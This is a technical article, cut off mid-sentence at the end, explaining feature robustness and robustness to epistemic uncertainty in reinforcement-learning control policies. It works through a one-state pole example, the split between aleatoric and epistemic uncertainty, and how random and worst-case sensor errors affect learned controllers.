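# Feature robustness and robustness to epistemic uncertainty in reinforcement-learning control policies

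## How a learned control policy works and where errors enter

A control policy is a rule that turns what a controller observes into an action. For example, a drone's control policy can read its motion sensors and set the speed of its rotors. Engineers traditionally derive such rules from equations of motion. Reinforcement learning finds them by trial and error, mostly in simulation. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists walking robots, dexterous robot hands and drones that beat human racing champions among the achievements of reinforcement learning.

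A learned policy can fail because its inputs are noisy or because the system it controls differs from the one it learned on. Feature robustness is how little a policy's performance falls when random noise enters its inputs. The name comes from supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, but most reinforcement-learning papers use the term "observation robustness". Robustness to epistemic uncertainty, or epistemic robustness, means acceptable performance on every system consistent with the available knowledge.

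The word "robust" alone does not show which of these an author means. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) collected definitions of robust reinforcement learning, and the two they took from recent surveys concern only uncertainty about how the controlled system behaves. Their own definition is wider and covers everything the controller receives, including sensor readings. A policy could therefore meet the narrower definition and still perform badly with a cheap sensor.

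### The vocabulary

The state is the set of variables that describes the controlled system at one moment. For a drone, it would include position, speed and tilt. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes after an action. At each step the controller also receives a reward, a single number that scores how well it is doing. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) compares these terms with those of control theory. Much of the difference is in sign and notation. Control engineers minimise a cost, which is a reward with the sign flipped.

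What the designer wants is a high total over time, not a high reward at any one step. The return is that total, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (the discount factor) a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward today. The value function V(x) gives the return to expect from state x under a particular policy. As Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, point out, a state can bring a poor reward now and still have a high value, if good states usually follow it. Values at neighbouring steps obey the Bellman equation,

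V(x) = expected value of [ r + γ V(x_next) ],

so an estimate of the value one step ahead improves the estimate for the present state, and a program can learn values without waiting for the task to end.

Training repeats a cycle in which the program reads the state, applies an action, records the next state and the reward, and uses the record to adjust the policy. The program is not told which action was correct, and the reward may arrive long after the action that led to it. In the actor-critic methods that Vernade and colleagues explain, training adjusts two functions, the critic and the actor. The critic estimates the return that follows from each action in each state. The actor is the policy, usually a neural network, and each update shifts it towards actions with high estimated returns.

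Training takes many trials. Reinforcement learning developed largely in simulators, which can run millions of trials without breaking hardware. Control theory developed on physical systems, where stability took priority over optimality. Training in simulation matters here because the simulated system always differs from the real one in some way.

### What the policy does not receive

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. If the dynamics are random, they give a probability for each possible next state.

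A Markov decision process assumes that the policy receives the state itself, but real controllers receive sensor readings. The partially observable version of the model therefore adds a set of observations and a sensor model, which gives the probability of each reading in each state. Aljalbout and colleagues note that this version reduces to the ordinary one if the sensors report the full state without noise. A simulator can provide the exact state, but hardware seldom does. Without it, the best action depends on the whole history of readings and actions. In theory, the controller condenses this history into a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in, though in practice many policies use a short list of features computed from the raw readings.

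*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of information that can be missing from a policy's readings. In the first case, noise or an obstruction hides the state. In the second, parameters of the dynamics change, but the change isn't included in the readings. Feature robustness concerns hidden states, and epistemic robustness concerns hidden dynamics. People confuse the two partly because the formal model treats both as missing information.

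### Once round the loop

A controller works in a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the changed state produces the next reading. Open-loop control instead sends a fixed sequence of actions without using any readings. In *Robust Gymnasium*, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built test tasks by inserting disturbances at successive points in the closed loop, and this section follows their order.

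The control loop begins with sensor readings, which can contain errors. For a robot hand that locates objects by camera, *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists calibration errors, changing light, obstructed views and the limits of estimating an object's position from images. Many simulators add Gaussian noise of constant size, but real sensor noise often depends on the state and persists from one reading to the next. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, reward depends on the true state rather than the sensor reading, so a bad reading does harm only through the action the policy takes in response.

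The command then goes to the actuator, the motor or valve that carries it out. Most simulators model a motor as delivering exactly the requested torque at once. Real motors lag, and their gears have slack. A drop in battery voltage also lowers the available torque, which first affects policies that operate near the hardware's limits.

Errors can also enter through the simulator's dynamics. The simulator may have the wrong mass or friction, which makes the robot overshoot or fall short, or it may lack a mechanism altogether. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team of Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes an imagined fleet of robots whose pulls on office drawers keep stalling, although each approach and grasp looks correct in the logs. The real drawers have a soft-close damper and a catch that the simulated drawer lacks, and adjusting the simulated friction would not add them.

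The last place errors can enter is outside the control loop, in the data or simulator used for training. Trial and error reinforces any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong, so a high training score is weak evidence that a policy will work elsewhere. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested several algorithms under changed conditions and found that selecting one by training score led to the wrong choice.

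Knowing where an error enters does not yet tell us what kind of error it is. Zhao and colleagues allow each part of the loop to go wrong on two time scales. Noise takes a new value at every step. A parameter keeps its value throughout a run and may differ from the value in training. Their examples fill a small grid:

| Part of the loop | New at every step | Constant, but different from training |
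|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Noise in the robot's sense of its own joints | A different camera |
| Actuator | Noise inside the motor | Wear in the motor |
| Dynamics | Changing wind | Mass of the object, friction |

The two columns correspond roughly to aleatoric uncertainty (inherent randomness) and epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge), as Rigter (2022) uses the terms in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. The boundary is not completely sharp, since motors drift slowly as they heat up. In principle, simple experiments can locate a fault. *Physical AI* recommends replaying one sequence of commands in the simulator and on the hardware. If the responses differ, the dynamics are at fault. To check the sensors, engineers compare simulated and real readings in matching states.

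Feedback makes all of this harder to predict. According to *Physical AI*, the closed loop amplifies any gap, because an early mistake takes the robot into a state that training did not cover, where its next action is worse. If a policy that copies an expert errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, then in the worst case the amount by which it falls short of the expert's performance over T steps grows as T²ε, so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the shortfall. Feedback can also shrink errors, which is the reason for using it. In the example system below, a single number determines whether feedback amplifies errors or shrinks them.

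### Distribution shift

Distribution shift, in the sense used here, is a difference between the conditions of training and those of use. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make the idea exact. They take everything that happens in one step (state, reading, action, next state, reward) and write its joint probability as a product of five factors:

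p(state) × p(reading given state) × p(action given state and reading) × p(next state given state and action) × p(reward given state, action and next state)

A shift has occurred when the joint probability differs between the two conditions because the mechanism behind at least one factor has changed. The state factor counts only at the start of a run, since later states follow from the other mechanisms. The definition also covers changes during use, such as a part breaking.

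A shift is a change in the rules that produce the data, so unfamiliar data alone are not a shift. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, every reading differs from the last, but a shift occurs only when the rule changes, for example to two cells per step. Sensor noise is likewise not a shift if the policy trained with the same noise, but noise that is larger in use than in training is a shift in the reading factor. A payload heavier than in training is a shift in the next-state factor.

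Some shifts can't be detected from individual sensor readings. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, a robot starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, but the camera image is mirrored. The camera shows "left" 70% of the time in both cases, so the change may stay hidden until the robot moves. Wibowo and colleagues also classified a selection of studies by the factor each one changed, and none tested a shift in the sensor.

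### An example system with one state

A system with a single state variable is enough to show how noise and a wrong model act on the loop. Its dynamics are

x_next = a x + u.

The state x is the distance from a target at zero, for instance how far a balanced pole leans from the vertical. The action u is a push. The number a says what happens without a push, and in the model it is 1.1, so an uncorrected lean grows by 10% per step and is more than a hundred times larger after fifty steps. The sensor gives the reading

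y = x + v,

where v is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn afresh at each step and independent of everything before it. The policy pushes against the reading in proportion to its size:

u = −k y.

The gain k is the only parameter to learn. Training could mean trying many values of k in a simulator where a = 1.1 and the reward is −x². Most real policies use a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights instead of k.

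To get the closed loop, put the reading into the policy, which gives u = −k x − k v, and put that into the dynamics:

x_next = (a − k) x − k v.

Vernade and colleagues do the same with matrices for systems of any size. If the absolute value of the factor a − k is below 1, deviations shrink from step to step and the system is stable. If it is above 1, they grow without limit. With a = 1.1, any gain between 0.1 and 2.1 gives stability. The term −k v is the noise multiplied by the gain, since noise reaches the state only through the policy's action. A gain of zero would keep the noise out, but the pole would fall.

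The noise never stops, so x never settles at zero. What settles is its variance, which here equals the average of x² and so measures the average cost per step. Because v is independent of x, the variances of the two parts add:

Var(x_next) = (a − k)² Var(x) + k².

In the long run the variance is the same from one step to the next. Setting the two sides equal and solving gives

Var(x) = k² / (1 − (a − k)²), provided that |a − k| < 1.

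With k = 0.6, a − k = 0.5 and the variance is 0.36 / (1 − 0.25) = 0.48. If a run starts exactly on target, the variance quickly approaches this value, reaching 0.36, 0.45 and 0.47 after one, two and three steps. The typical deviation is the square root of 0.48, about 0.7. This is smaller than the typical sensor error of 1 because the state at any moment reflects many past readings, whose errors partly cancel.

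Feature robustness here concerns how the loop behaves when the noise v is large. If the variance of v rises from 1 to 4 while k stays at 0.6, the variance of x also rises fourfold, to 1.92. Performance is worse, but no amount of noise can make this linear system unstable, because v does not appear in a − k.

Epistemic robustness concerns how well the policy works when a is not the 1.1 that the model assumes. Suppose a is really 1.5 and the noise is back at its original level. Then a − k = 0.9 and the variance is 0.36 / 0.19, or 1.89. Someone who knew only the average cost could hardly distinguish this case from the noisier sensor. But at a = 1.7, a − k reaches 1.1, so the lean grows by 10% per step and has no finite long-run variance. The model predicts the same growth rate for a pole with no controller.

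## Random noise and missing knowledge

A noisier sensor and a wrong value of a can raise the pole's average cost by nearly the same amount. An engineer who properly analysed enough recordings would learn that a is 1.5 and not 1.1, but would still not know what the sensor noise v will be at the next step. Uncertainty about a is epistemic, from the Greek for knowledge, while uncertainty about the next v is aleatoric, from the Latin for dice.

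Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that no amount of data can remove under a given model and set of sensors. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. For example, someone who knows that a die is fair has no epistemic uncertainty about the next throw, but six outcomes are still possible. Rigter explains that in a Markov decision process, epistemic uncertainty is doubt about which dynamics and reward function are the true ones, while aleatoric uncertainty is the variation between runs that would remain even for someone who knew both exactly. Some control papers call epistemic uncertainty "parametric" and aleatoric uncertainty "internal".

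### Splitting a variance

The law of total variance separates the two parts. Let y be a quantity to predict, and let m be one of several models that the data leave possible. Then

Var(y) = average over m of Var(y given m) + variance over m of Mean(y given m).

The average of the models' variances measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of their means measures epistemic uncertainty. The two add up exactly to the total variance. The difference between y and the overall mean is the sum of two steps, one from y to the mean of model m and one from there to the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages zero because, under any given model, the step from y to that model's mean averages zero.

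An ensemble is a set of models trained separately on the same task. Suppose the five members of an ensemble predict the next position of a robot arm as 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and each estimates the noise variance as 0.09. The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average noise variance, 0.09. The epistemic part is the average squared distance of the five predictions from their mean of 1.0, which is (0.01 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.01) / 5 = 0.004. Noise makes up about 96% of the total variance of 0.094, so a perfect model would hardly narrow the forecast. If the outer two members had predicted 0.4 and 1.6, the epistemic part would be 0.144, and more data would probably help.

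Variance suits the pole as a measure of uncertainty because the loss is x². *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the measure of uncertainty follows from the loss function. Squared error leads to variance, and a logarithmic score for probability forecasts leads to entropy.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables*, applied the law to the cost that a learned model predicts for a policy. They sampled 50 versions of the dynamics that fitted the data, ran each 25 times with new noise, and averaged the cost within each version. Averaging removes most of the noise, so the remaining differences between the 50 averages come mainly from the dynamics.

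The 0.004 in the example is only as reliable as the ensemble that produced it. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) trained ensembles of eight small networks on a problem whose epistemic uncertainty was known to be 0.368, in units of entropy, and could not be reduced by the training data. The networks' disagreement, in the same units, fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. All eight had converged on the same uncertain forecast, so they agreed even though none could predict the answer.

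### How the model and the sensors change the split

Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the two definitions with the task of predicting how far a car on a motorway travels in a given time. Suppose half the cars drive at 80 km/h and half at 120 km/h, so that in six minutes they cover 8 or 12 km. If nobody records the speed, the best forecast is 10 km with a variance of 4. This uncertainty is aleatoric because data on more cars will not lower it. If the data include each car's speed, the distance is predictable and the variance is zero. But if every recorded car drove at 80 km/h, the forecast for a faster car has epistemic uncertainty, which observing some faster cars would resolve.

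The cars behave identically in all three cases. Similarly, when a robot without a scale lifts parcels of varying weight, the weight looks like noise in the arm's response. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifier confidence, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, even though it is usually defined as irreducible.

Simplifying a model has the opposite effect. Simpler models for forecasting earthquake shaking have larger aleatoric and smaller epistemic uncertainty, according to a conference abstract from the Seismological Society of America. A simple model has few parameters to be unsure about, and the effects it omits appear as scatter. If a simulation leaves out a drawer's soft-close damper, an engineer who fits the simulated friction to real drawers will find unexplained stalls and may attribute them to chance.

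Researchers disagree about whether such a misfit is aleatoric or epistemic. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post by Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, sets out both positions. The misfit counts as aleatoric if the family of models is fixed, because no amount of data removes it, and as epistemic if the engineer may choose a richer family, because that can reduce it.

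The split also depends on which data an engineer can get. Young proves this with a simple problem. All the training data come from one place, where the labels are fair coin tosses. The task is to predict the label at a second place, where it equals a hidden bit. No amount of training data gives any information about the bit, but one observation at the second place reveals it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove.

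A sensor's constant offset can also be impossible to determine from its own readings. Suppose a cart is on a level track, its starting position is unknown, and its position sensor may have a constant offset. A cart that starts at 3 metres with no offset and one that starts at 2 metres with an offset of 1 metre give the same readings, apart from noise, under every sequence of commands. An engineer therefore couldn't determine the offset even from a year of logged data, but could find it quickly by checking the cart's position with a tape measure.

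### Whether the distinction is real

If the label "aleatory" or "epistemic" changes whenever someone adds a sensor, it may not describe the world at all. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) made this argument in *Aleatory or epistemic?* for structural engineering, where "aleatory" is the usual spelling. A modeller calls an uncertainty epistemic if they see a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if they don't. As Kirchhof and his co-authors retell the argument, an uncertainty stays epistemic while the modeller still has questions to ask and becomes aleatory when the modeller stops asking, so the label records what the modeller intends to do. The uncertainty becomes epistemic again if anyone thinks of a new question.

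*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of a coin could predict its toss better than chance. The paper concludes that the distinction between random noise and missing knowledge is unambiguous only within a particular model.

In actor-critic training, the values that the critic must learn keep shifting because the policy keeps changing. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (Özalp, 2026) treats this shifting as aleatoric uncertainty, even when the environment contains no randomness, because the critic cannot remove it. Many earlier methods train several critics and lower the value estimate where they disagree, which penalizes epistemic uncertainty. Özalp's method instead penalizes aleatoric uncertainty, using one critic and lowering the estimate where that critic predicts a wide spread.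 Özalp argues that high epistemic uncertainty marks unfamiliar states, which training should explore rather than avoid.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen reply that the choice of label still determines what to do next, because it shows which uncertainties an engineer could reduce. They add that the distinction also matters statistically, because epistemic uncertainty can make random events depend on one another. Suppose a sensor has fresh noise of variance 1 in each reading and an unknown fixed offset that also has variance 1 across sensors of that make. The error of a single reading has variance 2 however the parts are labelled. In the average of 100 readings, the noise contributes only 0.01, but the offset is the same in every reading and still contributes 1, so the variance is 1.01. An engineer who had treated everything as fresh noise would expect 0.02, about fifty times too little.

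Depeweg and colleagues found that separating the two kinds of uncertainty also helped in control. They used about 30,000 steps recorded on a simulated industrial plant, mostly in the middle of its operating range. They penalized one set of policies for all variation in predicted cost and another only for the epistemic part. The policies with the epistemic penalty achieved a better trade-off between low cost and a small gap between predicted and actual cost. The penalty on all variation also discouraged actions whose results were random but well understood.

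For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether uncertainty is labelled as random noise or missing knowledge. According to the Seismological Society's abstract, the average seismic hazard at a site does not depend on how an analyst divides the uncertainty. A nuclear-safety report by PNNL, a United States government laboratory, mentions the view that an ambiguous label is unimportant if it leaves the insights for a decision unchanged. Keeping the two kinds separate also takes a lot of work. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviewed guidance that requires the separation in seismic studies, and expected that handling uncertainty would take up much of the effort in any study that followed it.

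Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen seem right that nobody can label an uncertainty as random noise or missing knowledge without first choosing a model and a set of sensors. But the modeller's choice is limited, because whether an error repeats from one reading to the next is a physical fact. An engineer who gets it wrong will compute the wrong variance for the average of the readings.

### Random or unknown, sensor or dynamics

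It is tempting to equate sensor errors with noise and errors in the dynamics with missing knowledge. Whether an error is random or unknown is a separate question from where it enters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Random (aleatoric) | Unknown (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | White noise, independent at every step | Uncalibrated offset |
| Dynamics | Wind gusts | Unknown payload mass |

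This table sorts errors by what the engineer could know, unlike Zhao and colleagues' grid, which sorted them by how quickly they change. For example, a weighed payload is constant and may differ from the training payload, but its mass is not uncertain.

All four errors fit into the pole example. With an offset b in the sensor and a gust w at each step, the equations become

y = x + b + v,

x_next = a x + u + w,

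and an unknown payload on the pole makes a uncertain. Feature robustness concerns v, and epistemic robustness concerns mainly a, so the two properties differ in both respects at once. That may be why people so often merge the questions. The offset and the gusts are the cases that show the difference.

Take the offset first, with no gusts and a = 1.1. Putting u = −k y into the dynamics gives

x_next = (a − k) x − k b − k v.

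The noise averages zero, so the pole settles around the value of x that satisfies x = (a − k) x − k b, which is

x = −k b / (1 − a + k).

With k = 0.6 and b = 1, the pole rests 1.2 away from the target. Its average cost is 1.2² plus the earlier noise variance of 0.48, or 1.92. A sensor with no offset and four times the noise variance also gave 1.92, so an engineer who looked only at the cost could not tell which sensor was in use or how to fix it. Lowering the gain to 0.19 reduces the noisy sensor's cost from 1.92 to 0.84, because less noise gets through to the action. The same change moves the offset sensor's resting point from 1.2 to 2.1 away from the target and raises its cost to about 4.7. At the original gain, calibration would reduce the offset sensor's cost to 0.48 but would not help the noisy sensor.

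Gusts are random. Even with perfect sensor readings, exact knowledge of a and the best possible gain, the latest gust, w, would still move the pole because it arrives after the policy has acted. An engineer can learn how strong gusts usually are, which helps in choosing the gain.

### Three sources usually listed as epistemic

Lists of the causes of epistemic uncertainty often include noisy training data, imprecise measurement and changing environments. Only part of each belongs there.

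Noisy training data leave the fitted parameters uncertain. If an engineer measures a constant n times with independent noise of variance σ², the average has variance

σ² / n.

Aleatoric noise in each measurement leaves epistemic uncertainty about the constant. This uncertainty shrinks as the number of measurements, n, grows. With the noise variance of 0.09 from the ensemble example, the average of 9 measurements has a variance of 0.01, and the average of 900 has a variance of 0.0001. The ensemble's disagreement of 0.004 is about the variance expected among averages of 22 measurements each.

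This rule assumes that the noise affects only the output of the fit. If it also affects the input, more data can make an engineer confident of a wrong answer. Suppose someone estimates a from the pole's own readings, with gain 0.6 and neither offset nor gusts, by fitting a straight line to y_next − u against y. The true relation is y_next − u = a x + v_next, but the horizontal axis shows x + v in place of x. The extra scatter flattens the line, and as the record grows its slope approaches

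a Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(v)) = 1.1 × 0.48 / 1.48 ≈ 0.36.

A pole with a = 0.36 would right itself without a controller. A longer record only tightens the estimate around the false value. The error is still epistemic, because an engineer who knows the noise variance can correct the slope with a better model of the measurements.

Measurement error is epistemic when it is a fixed, unknown offset and aleatoric when it is random noise that changes with each reading. Physicists have long distinguished systematic from statistical errors, and *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, gives these as alternative names for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. An accuracy of ±1 mm on a data sheet may refer to either kind of error. Repeated readings of one object measure the noise, but finding the offset requires an object of known size.

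Knowledge of an environment becomes outdated when the environment changes. Suppose 900 tests have put a very close to 1.1, and someone then hangs a weight on the pole that raises it to 1.5. Uncertainty about the present value is epistemic, since new tests would reduce it, but the variance calculated from the old tests is as small as before and does not reflect this uncertainty. Pooling the data does little to help, since 900 old tests and 100 equally precise new ones would average 1.14. The engineer has to discard old data or give it less weight. Changes that follow a known random pattern, as gusts may, are aleatoric and need no such correction.

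### Two borderline cases

Noise of unknown variance appears to belong in both columns of the table. Each new value is aleatoric, but uncertainty about the variance is epistemic, because the variance is a fixed number that can be estimated from data. If the noise is Gaussian, 200 readings of a known state are enough to estimate the variance to within about 10%. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe wind loads on buildings in the same way. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from records, so their model of the randomness is itself uncertain. One remedy they discuss is a two-layer model, in which the outer layer gives probabilities for the unknown statistics and the inner layer gives the random loads for each possible value of those statistics.

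The distinction between random noise and missing knowledge matters when the result is a probability of failure. Li and colleagues consider a structure whose strength has mean 50 and standard deviation 10, under a load with mean 20 and standard deviation 4, both Gaussian. If those four numbers are exact, the structure fails with probability 0.0027. If the mean strength is really 45, the probability is about 0.010, nearly four times as high. A single failure probability would not show how much the risk depends on the estimate of mean strength.

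For the pole, the share of uncertainty that the law of total variance classes as epistemic depends on the quantity being predicted. Suppose the variance of v is either 1 or 4, with equal probability. Both models predict an average sensor error of zero, so for the next error the epistemic part is zero and the whole variance of 2.5 is aleatoric. For the long-run average cost at k = 0.6, the models predict 0.48 and 1.92. This disagreement is the only uncertainty about the cost, so all of it is epistemic. For a controller, the natural quantity is cost, which Depeweg and colleagues used.

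A slowly drifting sensor is harder to classify. Suppose its offset changes at each step by a small random amount with variance 0.01. Over a few steps the offset is nearly constant, so calibration works. A thousand steps after calibration, the uncertainty about the offset has grown to a variance of 10. Future drift is aleatoric because nobody can predict it, but an engineer could measure the drift that has already happened, so uncertainty about that part is epistemic.

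Continuous calibration does not remove all of it. Suppose the engineer compares the sensor with an exact reference at every step, and each comparison has noise of variance 1. If the offset were constant, its variance after n comparisons would be 1/n and would approach zero. With drift, each step first adds 0.01 to the variance P left by the previous step, and the new comparison then reduces it:

P_new = (P + 0.01) / (P + 0.01 + 1).

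The uncertainty settles at about 0.095, roughly what ten comparisons achieve for a constant offset, because older comparisons lose their value as fast as new ones arrive. By the definition, this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric for this sensor and calibration method, even though the offset has a definite value at every moment. A less noisy reference would lower it and turn part of it back into epistemic uncertainty.

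## Feature robustness: tolerating noise in the inputs

Calibration can remove a sensor's fixed offset, but each reading still contains fresh noise, and the policy has to act on it. Feature robustness describes how well it copes. If J is a policy's expected return, its loss from noise is

fall = J(exact readings) − J(noisy readings),

where the policy, the dynamics and the starting states are the same in both terms. A smaller fall means a more robust policy. The fall depends on the noise as well as on the policy, so a figure for robustness means little without the kind and size of the noise.

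### Origin in supervised learning

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021) used the term "feature robustness" in *Relative Flatness and Generalization* to help explain why some neural networks perform well on data outside the training set. A network's early layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called features, and its later layers turn the features into a prediction. Petzka and colleagues shift the features of each training example by a small fraction of their size and calculate the average change in loss. The network is feature-robust if this average change stays under a set limit for every shift up to a fraction δ of the features' size.

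Robustness of this kind depends on the network's weights. Suppose the next layer multiplies the features z by a matrix of weights w, and a matrix A describes the shift. Then

w (z + A z) = (w + w A) z,

so shifting the features has exactly the same effect as shifting the weights. If small changes to the trained weights hardly raise the loss, small changes to the features hardly raise it either. For shifts in random directions, Petzka and colleagues prove that the average rise in loss is approximately

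δ² κ / (2m),

where m is the number of features and κ measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, taking their size into account. A low κ means a flat loss. For a linear model with squared error, κ is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a model with small weights is less sensitive to errors in its features.

The result requires the correct answer to stay the same when the features shift. This is reasonable for photographs, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Flatness no longer predicted how well a network did on new examples when synthetic data broke this condition. Sensor noise meets the condition automatically, because a bad reading does not move the pole and so does not change the best push.

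In control, the perturbed features are the policy's inputs, and an error in them also alters later states. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for controllers that plan with a learned model, describes attacks that corrupt only selected camera frames and still degrade behaviour over a long run. In the pole example with a gain of 0.6, one reading that is wrong by 1 leaves the pole 0.6 from the target, then 0.3, then 0.15. The squared deviations (0.36, 0.09, 0.0225 and so on) add up to 0.48, and a quarter of that total comes after the first step. With a gain of 0.191, the first squared deviation is only 0.036, but the total is 0.21, nearly six times as much. Comparing the two policies by their first-step errors alone would therefore overstate the advantage of the lower gain, which is ten times better on that step but only about twice as good overall.

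### Measuring the fall

Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, work with costs instead of rewards and call the rise in expected cost the "excess risk under noise". Dividing by the cost without noise gives a rate:

rate = (cost with noise − cost without noise) / cost without noise.

If noise raises one policy's cost from 10 to 12 and another's from 20 to 21, their rates are 0.2 and 0.05. The second policy looks four times as robust, yet its cost is higher both with and without noise. The rate is also undefined for the pole's long-run cost, which is zero when the readings are exact.

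Looking only at the fall in return can be just as misleading. In *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022) prove that a policy that acts the same way whatever the reading has a fall of zero. For example, a pole controller with zero gain lets the pole topple just as fast with a perfect sensor as with a bad one. Their method therefore prioritizes the return on exact readings. The designer sets how much of that return can be given up, and training then searches for the most robust policy within that limit.

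Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues used their measure to test whether randomness during training makes a policy more robust. The randomness came from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for varied actions. They trained ten policies at each of five bonus sizes, including zero. All fifty were trained on exact readings with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the policies finished on the same objective. The researchers then tested the policies with Gaussian noise of three strengths added to the readings.

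The policies controlled two chaotic systems. On the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection, robustness kept improving as the bonus grew. On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts among other things, it improved up to a threshold and then got worse. In both systems, the size of the policy network's weights, multiplied across layers, followed much the same pattern. This product limits how steeply the action can change with the reading. A moderate bonus therefore probably improves robustness by making the policies less sensitive, but the experiment did not vary the weights separately, so it shows only a correlation.

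### The best gain for a noisy sensor

For the pole, the most robust useful policy has an exact formula. It is the gain that minimises the long-run variance,

Var(x) = k² / (1 − (a − k)²).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to k is zero, which after cancelling common factors leaves

1 − (a − k)² = k (a − k).

Adding (a − k)² to both sides gives 1 = a (a − k), so

k = a − 1/a.

With a = 1.1, the best gain is 0.191, which gives a variance of a² − 1 = 0.21, less than half the 0.48 at a gain of 0.6. The best gain is low because a weak response spreads the correction over more readings.

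A gain of 0.191 makes the controller slow to respond. It takes more than seven steps to halve a deviation, while a gain of 1.1 would return the pole to the target in one step if the readings were exact. The low gain is also suitable only if nothing else disturbs the pole. If gusts of variance 1 push it as well, the best gain rises to about 0.70, because a slow controller lets the effects of the gusts accumulate. The low gain also requires the true value of a to be close to 1.1.

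### Random noise and worst-case errors

Random noise arises independently of the policy, but a worst-case perturbation is the sequence of errors in the input readings, within a set bound, that most reduces a particular policy's return. It matters when a designer fears tampering, or knows the largest possible error but not how often errors of each size occur.

Suppose each reading of the pole is wrong by +1 or −1 with equal probability. This noise has mean 0 and variance 1, so the variance formula still applies. If an adversary chooses the signs instead, the most harmful choice for gains between 0.1 and 1.1 is the same sign every time, because each wrong push then adds to the effect of the last. The errors then act like the uncalibrated offset, which leaves the pole k / (1 − a + k) away from the target.

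| Gain | Average cost, random signs | Average cost, worst signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.191 | 0.21 | 4.41 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 1.44 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

The best gain for random noise, 0.191, does badly against an adversary. The best gain for the worst case is 1.1, which makes the next state −1.1 times the latest error, so the order of the errors' signs makes no difference. When the noise is random, however, a gain of 1.1 has nearly six times the control cost of a gain of 0.191.

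Errors can follow a harmful pattern even when no adversary chooses them. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained four algorithms without disturbances to balance a pole on a moving cart, then disturbed the readings in several ways. All four coped well with white noise, and even a large error that lasted two steps did little harm. But performance quickly dropped to zero under a sawtooth or triangle wave, whose errors keep the same sign for several steps.

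Learned policies can fail much more severely under worst-case errors than under random noise. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared two policies for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They trained one with ordinary PPO and the other with a version that penalises choosing different actions for similar readings. Each normalised reading could be off by up to 0.15.

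| Readings | Return, ordinary PPO | Return, PPO with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 7,117 | 3,632 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 3,619 |
| Most harmful errors found | −660 | 3,028 |

Random noise lowered ordinary PPO's return by 1,631 points and the penalised policy's by only 13, so the penalised policy is far more robust by this measure. But ordinary PPO's return under random noise was still about 50% higher. On average, it would be the better choice for a robot whose sensors are merely noisy, though its results varied widely from run to run. Under the most harmful errors, its return was negative because the robot ran backwards.

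### Filtering and memory

A filter reduces noise before the policy acts by combining each new reading with earlier ones. The standard example is the Kalman filter, which gives the smallest expected squared error for a linear system with Gaussian noise. It keeps an estimate of the state and the variance of that estimate's error.

Suppose the filter predicts that the pole is at 0, with variance 1. A sensor with noise variance 0.25 then reads 1.5. The new estimate is a weighted average,

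estimate = (1 − K) × prediction + K × reading,

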